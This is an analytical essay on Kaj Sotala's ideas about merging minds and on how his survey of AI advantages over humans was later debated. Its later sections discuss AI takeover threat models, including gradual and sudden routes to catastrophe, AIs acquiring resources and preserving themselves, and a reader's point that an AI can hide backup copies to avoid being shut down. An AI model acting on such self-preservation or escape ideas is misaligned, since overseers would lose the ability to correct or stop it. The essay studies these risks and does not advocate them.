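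A link between minds has to write to the brain as well as read from it, so more electrodes would not be enough. Commercial brain-computer interfaces only read, according to Live in the Future. It also reports that most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within a month, leaving about 150 of 1,024 channels working. Older designs have lasted better. Hahn et al. (2026) found in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* that most of the arrays implanted in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. But that result concerns reading movements from small arrays. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, describes the safety evidence as fragmented, with small groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up.

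Every thread also displaces brain tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out. The patent, issued in November 2026, describes a different approach. Neurons grown outside the body would lie on the cortex and grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would read them, and light would write to them. A patent doesn't show that a device works, but this one suggests that "improving current techniques" to reach millions of connections may mean replacing those techniques rather than adding more wires.

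### How few fibers are enough

The connection required may be smaller than a full corpus callosum. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely to a fourth, BT, who had kept about a centimeter at the back. They touched a finger of each blindfolded patient and asked the patient to indicate the same place, sometimes with the same hand and sometimes with the other. Using the other hand requires the hemispheres to share information. One of the patients with a complete cut was right 26 times out of 26 with the same hand but only 4 times out of 30 with the other. BT was right every time with either hand, and he did equally well on tests of vision and language. The researchers had expected him to pass only the visual tests.

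Brain scans of the same patient support this. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in his two hemispheres was as well integrated as in a healthy brain. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, the psychologist Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, asks whether a unified consciousness requires some critical number of fibers, which nobody yet knows. The corpus callosum is seven to ten centimeters long, so BT's remaining centimeter may contain tens of millions of fibers. This would put the requirement at perhaps a tenth of the full number, which is still thousands of times more connections than any implant provides.

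BT is also a single patient, and the researchers tested him about six years after his operation, so his brain had had time to reorganize. His hemispheres had grown up together and been fully connected until he was 22, a history that two strangers' brains would not share. The pattern of the wiring probably matters too. *Parallel Wires*, a study of the visual part of the corpus callosum, found that signals from the left and right sides of the visual field travel in separate streams, so engineers might have to connect the right places, not just enough of them.

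Researchers also disagree about whether cutting the corpus callosum creates two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported patients who could respond with either hand to things shown to one hemisphere, and argued that their consciousness remained undivided. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity in their three patients, and suggest that in the earlier experiments one hemisphere may have picked up outward cues from the other. Their tests measure which information reaches each hand or speech, so they can't settle how many conscious minds a patient has. The prediction that two linked brains would become one mind depends on the answer to that question.

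The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head with a bridge between their brains, may be a closer comparison. Sebo describes them in a 2022 talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*. They report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts, and they can switch between joint and separate control of some limbs. Yet they remain two people, which shows that brains can share a great deal without merging into one mind. The case doesn't refute the prediction for a link between cortices, because the twins' bridge connects the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and they have had it since birth.

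### Readers of the draft

Sotala posted a draft on LessWrong in 2011, shortly before the journal's deadline. One reader called the neuroscience "greatly simplified" and complained that the problems in the draft all assumed two people would still be negotiating inside the merged mind. The reader thought the real dangers were damage from wrongly matched neurons and psychiatric illness after the rewiring. Sotala replied that the paper was only meant to introduce the idea and show that it was possible in principle. He expanded the passage on integration difficulties to acknowledge that nobody knows how to ensure that a merged mind stays sane. Most of the barriers discussed in the published paper still concern people's unwillingness to merge.

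Another reader found the draft overoptimistic and asked whether the link between hemispheres might have a pattern that would be hard to reproduce. Sotala was unsure and said he would see whether Valpola had a comment, since the neuroscience was Valpola's field. He added the examples of artificial senses, such as cochlear implants. The revised draft still called the proposal feasible in the "near future", which became the "foreseeable future" in print.

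Others had the opposite complaint, that everything was "disappointingly obvious". Sotala answered that it had not been obvious to him. Hanson and Shulman had assumed that uploads would stay separate, and he had dismissed the group minds of science fiction as a plot device. He had believed that brains differ too much to share a mental language, so that only a superintelligence could connect them. Talking with Valpola persuaded him that merging might be the easiest route to superhuman intelligence, rather than something that would come long after it. His 2009 post had already predicted that uploads would meld, so he had mainly changed his mind about how hard it would be. If the cortex doesn't run one common algorithm, his earlier worry about differences between brains would apply again.

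### Barriers and the loss of identity

Even if merging works, people may refuse it. Two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Someone might have secrets, or have promised to keep other people's. An enemy could sabotage a group by building a flawed mind and sending it to join. Sotala and Valpola also ask whether forcing someone to merge would be murder and whether a merged mind must honor contracts that its members signed. They suspect that bans on merging would have little effect if the advantages were large and the law hard to enforce.

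If Albert and Bob merge fully, the result is "Albob", who remembers both lives. On some theories of personal identity, psychological continuity is enough for survival, so Albob is both men. On others, Albert survives only if no one else is continuous with the same later person, so Albob is someone new and the original two are gone. Sotala and Valpola don't choose between these theories. They think Albob may feel that he is both men, and expect his feeling of being a particular person to fade as he merges with more minds. They compare such minds to bacteria, which take up useful genes from one another and don't need to preserve a genetic identity.

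They then argue that selection could make this attitude common. Suppose the best worker in a profession is 0.1 percent more effective than the second best and is willing to be copied without limit. Every employer might choose a copy of the best worker, so a tiny difference in skill would lead to a multimillionfold difference in the number of copies. Unlike children, copies inherit their original's preferences almost perfectly. If minds that don't care about preserving their identity gain an advantage by merging, they could therefore come to make up a large part of humanity.

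Copying alone does not ensure that the most skilled worker becomes the most numerous. If the second-best worker accepts 0.1 percent less pay, employers have no reason to prefer the best. The argument works in a market like Hanson's, where wages have already fallen to the cost of the hardware and the second best cannot accept less. It also requires that employers can detect a difference of 0.1 percent and that a million identical workers are as useful as a varied workforce. This selection requires cheap copies of whole minds, so it could not begin with exocortices attached to living brains.

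Also, selection for skill favors a particular view of identity only if merged minds outperform separate minds that communicate well, and if attachment to identity is what stops the others from merging. Sotala and Valpola weaken the second condition when they suggest that a person who wants to survive might let a copy merge while carrying on as before. They also leave open whether memories can be transferred without values. If so, the economist could take in the physicist's knowledge and keep his own goals, and there would be much less pressure to merge completely.

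In the paper's most extreme outcome, all minds share nearly all knowledge and differ only in what they ultimately want. Keeping track of preferences would then make more sense than keeping track of people. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge with one devoted to Sweden's, since serving both is fairly easy. A mind that only wanted to replicate would have an advantage over one that had to protect a particular landmark. This outcome depends on separating knowledge from values, because otherwise each exchange of memories would also change what the minds want.

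### Later work on connected minds

Sotala and Valpola returned to personal identity in a 2015 talk. The philosophers Danaher and Petersen cite the paper in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020). They distinguish rational unity, in which a group shares beliefs and goals and acts as one agent, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. They argue that companies and couples already have some rational unity, and mention the exocortex as a more speculative way to achieve phenomenological unity. Sotala and Valpola had claimed less, since they wrote about the mechanisms of attention and said they made no claims about why brain processes come with experience.

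Danaher and Petersen also point to an earlier version of the idea, the philosopher Paul Churchland's 1981 suggestion that people's brains could learn to communicate as the two hemispheres do. *Coalescing Minds* doesn't cite it. Danaher and Petersen's own contribution is mostly moral. The 2012 paper leaves open whether merging would be desirable, and they argue that it could be, because it might serve goods that people already value, such as intimacy and impartiality.

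Sebo, whose talk draws on joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, starts from Daniel Dennett's and Derek Parfit's views of the self rather than the 2012 paper. He separates networked minds, which have direct access to each other's mental states, from combined minds, which have some of the same states as parts. He thinks that connected minds still owe each other respect and compromise as long as they have separate values and perspectives. His approach also suggests an answer to the question about contracts. A mind might have to answer for what another mind connected to it did, just as a new president may have to apologize for a predecessor's actions without being to blame for them.

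## How the list of advantages was used, criticised and tested after 2012

Sotala himself made the most direct reuse of the 2012 survey when he condensed it into "AI advantages", an article for the wiki of the forum LessWrong that gives the survey as its only reference. He kept the four groups of advantages but narrowed the definition of an advantage to a factor that might favor AIs if they ever came into conflict with humans. The survey's definition requires no such conflict. The LessWrong team later republished the article in a series of wiki pages that it thought deserved more readers.

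### Danaher's Decisive Advantage Thesis

The philosopher John Danaher, who later wrote about hive minds with Petersen, analyzed Sotala's survey in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He treated it as evidence for what he called the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that future AIs could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. Sotala had not gone that far, since he left open how fully digital minds could realize their potential.

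Danaher was interested in the stronger claim because two arguments about advanced AI depend on it. One is the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Danaher infers that the first machine's advantages must be decisive, because otherwise an explosion would already have happened. This inference overlooks copying, because a machine that designs AI no better than a human does could still speed up the work a great deal if its owners could run a million copies.

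The other argument is that advanced AI would probably bring doom. Its first premise is that doom is likely if something vastly more powerful than humans has goals that conflict with theirs. Its second is that an AI more intelligent than humans would probably have both that power and such goals. Sotala's list supports only the claim about power. Danaher points out that this claim is important because an AI with bad goals and ordinary abilities would be no more worrying than a person with bad goals.

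He doubted that digital minds would co-operate as well as Sotala suggested, because a capacity for self-interest might be a "good trick" that any very capable machine would have, and even ants in a colony don't co-operate perfectly. How serious this problem is depends on what the minds want. Copies that all want the same result in the world have no reason to prefer their own survival to that of another copy that would do the job equally well. But if each copy wants to finish its own task or earn its own reward, their interests can conflict even though their code is identical.

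Danaher also found the links between the advantages and the two arguments "a little sketchy", because only the right kind of advantage would support each argument. An AI that never tires could outwork any human accountant and still be unable to design a better AI. He thought the survey supported the argument for doom more than the argument for an intelligence explosion, but that both needed more work.

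In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) supplied some of the missing steps. They describe a gradual route to catastrophe without an explosion. Because AGIs would have many advantages over human workers, employers would give them more and more work and decisions. Society would then find them hard to replace even if they stopped being obedient. Sotala and Yampolskiy separately describe a sudden route, which could begin with a breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware, AGIs using fast computers to design faster ones, or an AGI becoming intelligent enough to improve its own software at an increasing pace.

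This partly answers Danaher's second doubt. Copying and tireless work are enough for the gradual route, while the sudden one requires an advantage in hardware or AI research. Neither route guarantees doom, so Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and preserve itself, and that human values are hard to specify.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

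The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar list of ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of them have a counterpart in Sotala's survey. AI Impacts reprints Bostrom's list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Bostrom's item | Nearest item in Sotala's survey | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computational elements | More serial power | Bostrom compares neurons with processors, Sotala whole minds |
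| Internal communication speed | None | Sotala discusses communication between minds |
| Number of computational elements | More parallel power | Bostrom discusses what limits the size of brains |
| Storage capacity | Larger working memory | Bostrom adds long-term memory |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Freedom from fatigue | Sotala treats fatigue as part of motivation |
| Editability | Self-modification | Bostrom stresses how easy experiments would be |
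| Duplicability | Copying | Hardly any |
| Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation | Bostrom's example is a group of near-identical programs |
| Memory sharing | Transfer of skills | Bostrom requires a standard format for memories |
| New modules, modalities and algorithms | Better algorithms, new modules and senses | Bostrom combines what Sotala separates |

Sotala's list has no counterpart to Bostrom's item on how large a single mind can be. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 meters per second, so a signal can travel about 60 centimeters and back in ten milliseconds. A brain whose parts must all exchange signals that quickly can't be much wider. If signals traveled at the speed of light, the limit would be about 1,500 kilometers. Bostrom's list leaves out Sotala's fourth group, the human biases that a digital mind might avoid.

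His condition on memory sharing is stricter than anything in the survey. He expects that the first uploads could not easily exchange thoughts or knowledge, because each brain would store them differently. *Coalescing Minds* relies on the opposite view, that brains are enough alike for a standard interface to connect them.

Bostrom's passage does not mention Sotala. The reprint omits the endnotes, where a citation would be, so readers can't tell from it whether he used the survey. His vocabulary suggests a different source. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, had already written about duplicability, editability and goal coordination in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They also used the term "copy clan", which Bostrom uses for a group of near-identical programs with a common goal. It is unlikely that they and Bostrom invented the term independently.

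Neither work has a confirmed citation of Sotala's survey, and the overlap in ideas is weak evidence of borrowing. Muehlhauser and Salamon published in the same year as Sotala and belonged to the same small circle, where anyone could have taken the idea of copied workers from Hanson and that of united groups of copies from Shulman. Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might have specialized machinery for programming resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a codic cortex, which Sotala had also borrowed.

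### Quality of thought

When the wiki article reappeared on LessWrong, one reader asked where "quality intelligence" fitted in, meaning a tendency to come up with better concepts, predictions, strategies and arguments. The reader thought this was probably the most important advantage an AI could have. Sotala answered that he had meant to cover it under the design of new mental modules, since an AI could build a module to think better in a particular field.

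The reader still objected that an AI might simply be better at thinking, without having designed anything, and that more hardware would not explain the difference. Amazon's cloud computing service has more parallel power and memory than a person, but the person is smarter. A chess program can also beat a faster one that considers more moves, because it has a better sense of which moves are worth considering. Sotala replied that good intuitions for guiding a search are themselves a good module, and that what people call general intelligence is skill in some very widely useful domain. The reader accepted the point about modules but added that nobody needs to have designed this one. Developers might train a neural network that turns out to be qualitatively better than humans, with no part cleanly separate from the rest.

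The reader's argument is stronger. Sotala's survey describes a digital mind designing new modules for itself, whereas language models became capable through training by human developers, as the reader described. An AI could therefore be better than humans at thinking before it has changed anything about itself.

The same reader suggested several more advantages. An AI can hide a backup copy almost anywhere, which makes it harder to kill than a well-guarded human leader. It could also study an enormous record of human behavior, while humans would have little comparable data on AIs. Another reader thought forecasters had overlooked the co-operative advantages, because a group of near-identical AIs, each no more intelligent than a human, could look from the outside like a single mind taking over.

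One commenter argued that the advantages on the list mostly suggest that people will be able to automate tasks with weaker AIs than expected, not that there will be a sudden jump. A system that never sleeps and runs in a thousand copies may be worth using while it is still less intelligent than the people it replaces. Companies would then adopt AI earlier, and the change would take more years. This fits Sotala's 2012 warning that arguments about a hard takeoff distracted from slower dangers.

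### Sotala's later views

Sotala's 2017 paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is mainly about quality of thought and doesn't cite the 2012 survey. He asks how much better than humans an AI could become at using small amounts of data to learn which actions will further its goals. Critics had argued that beyond some point, extra intelligence isn't much use because the world is too unpredictable. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

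His evidence comes from research on human experts, who recognize familiar patterns and run simulations in their heads. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, these simulations usually handle about three causes and six steps. Sotala compares this with the results of a forecasting tournament. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, so he infers that a modestly larger simulation could make predictions much more accurate. His inference is reasonable within the human range, but a tournament between humans can't show how far the gains would continue beyond it.

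An early version of the paper, which Sotala first wrote in 2016, also weakens one of his hardware claims. In the survey he had suggested that more parallel power might act like a larger working memory, but in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* he writes that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory. People may differ in working memory because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which could depend on how the brain's networks are organized.

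The same version takes up the idea of several trains of thought from *Coalescing Minds*. Sotala starts from LIDA, a model of the mind in which small programs compete over what the system should attend to, and only the winners' information reaches the rest of the system. He proposes letting every group of programs above some threshold start its own stream of attention. For example, an AI asked whether Saudi Arabia will cut oil production could study the country's finances in one stream and world demand in another. Both streams would add their findings to a shared memory, and a supervising stream would divide resources between them. In software, designers can keep the streams separate by starting new copies of the parts that choose and carry out actions, which avoids some of the difficulty of separating streams in a living cortex.

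Sotala was more cautious about speed in the revised version than in the early one. The early version ended with the claim that takeover within days or weeks was plausible, which Sotala left out of the revised abstract and conclusion. There, Sotala wrote that progress would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware became available, and could be very fast if reaching superhuman ability mainly required scaling up what had already produced a human-level AI.

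In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Sotala argued that the AI systems of the time were still missing something important. He gave several language models a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board with three empty squares and asked for the shortest solution. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, though an online solver had found a 15-move solution. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. In another failure, Claude was co-writing a story and had a character leave a jacket in a closet but later touch an item in its pocket.

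Sotala took such mistakes as strong evidence that language models don't generalize well enough to become AGI without new breakthroughs. He added that he would not change his mind if later models passed the same tests, because developers could easily train models on those tests. The warning about training to the test is fair, but it means that only unfamiliar tasks could show him wrong. Models have since done original mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle novelty. The puzzle still shows a problem that the 2012 list does not cover, since Claude had the skill it needed but did not use it until Sotala pointed it in the right direction.

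### Algorithms and self-improvement

Sotala's example of better algorithms was a planning problem on which software improved by a factor of about 43,000 in fifteen years, or roughly twofold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in AI has improved faster, by about sixfold a year, which would add up to a factor of 43,000 in six years. Sotala was therefore right that algorithms leave a great deal of room for improvement, although these gains don't show that an AI can find the improvements by itself.

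Sotala describes a small failure of this kind in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Claude Sonnet 3.6 kept offering revised code that failed to fix bugs in short Python scripts it had written. Sotala then found the bug in about ten minutes. That model dates from 2024, so the example doesn't show what current models can do. But it illustrates how self-improvement could go wrong, since a mind that believes a failed change has worked could make itself worse.

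### Copying

Copying already works much as Sotala described. Developers can start another copy of a trained model, without new training, wherever they have the hardware to run it, so chips are the main limit on the number of copies. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling every five and a half months. Newer chips account for much of this increase, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

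No human workforce could expand that fast. But the estimate measures how much the chips could run, not how much useful work the agents do. The chips also belong to many competing owners who run different models, whereas in Sotala's most worrying scenarios one mind, or one family of copies, acquires the hardware for itself.

### Co-operation

Sotala's claim about perfect co-operation is harder to test, because today's agents are not the minds without self-interest that he described. He imagined designers who give every mind the same goals, while the developers of current models train them on human writing and reward them for success on many separate tasks. If these agents co-operate badly, that doesn't refute his claim about what designers could build.

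Copies of a current model can at least check each other's work. In his post on reasoning failures, Sotala asked Claude to write a character aged two or three, and it wrote one who thought like an older child. When he gave the text to Claude in a new chat and asked whether it suited the intended age, Claude judged the character to be between four and seven. But Sotala arranged this check himself, so it isn't evidence that copies would organize one. Because copies share their training, they may also share the mistakes they are meant to catch. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake. On the sliding puzzle, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid.

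One comment under Sotala's wiki article suggested that AIs with different goals might co-operate by showing each other their source code, so that each could check that the other would keep its side of a bargain. This would be hard for current models, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even their developers can't easily interpret.
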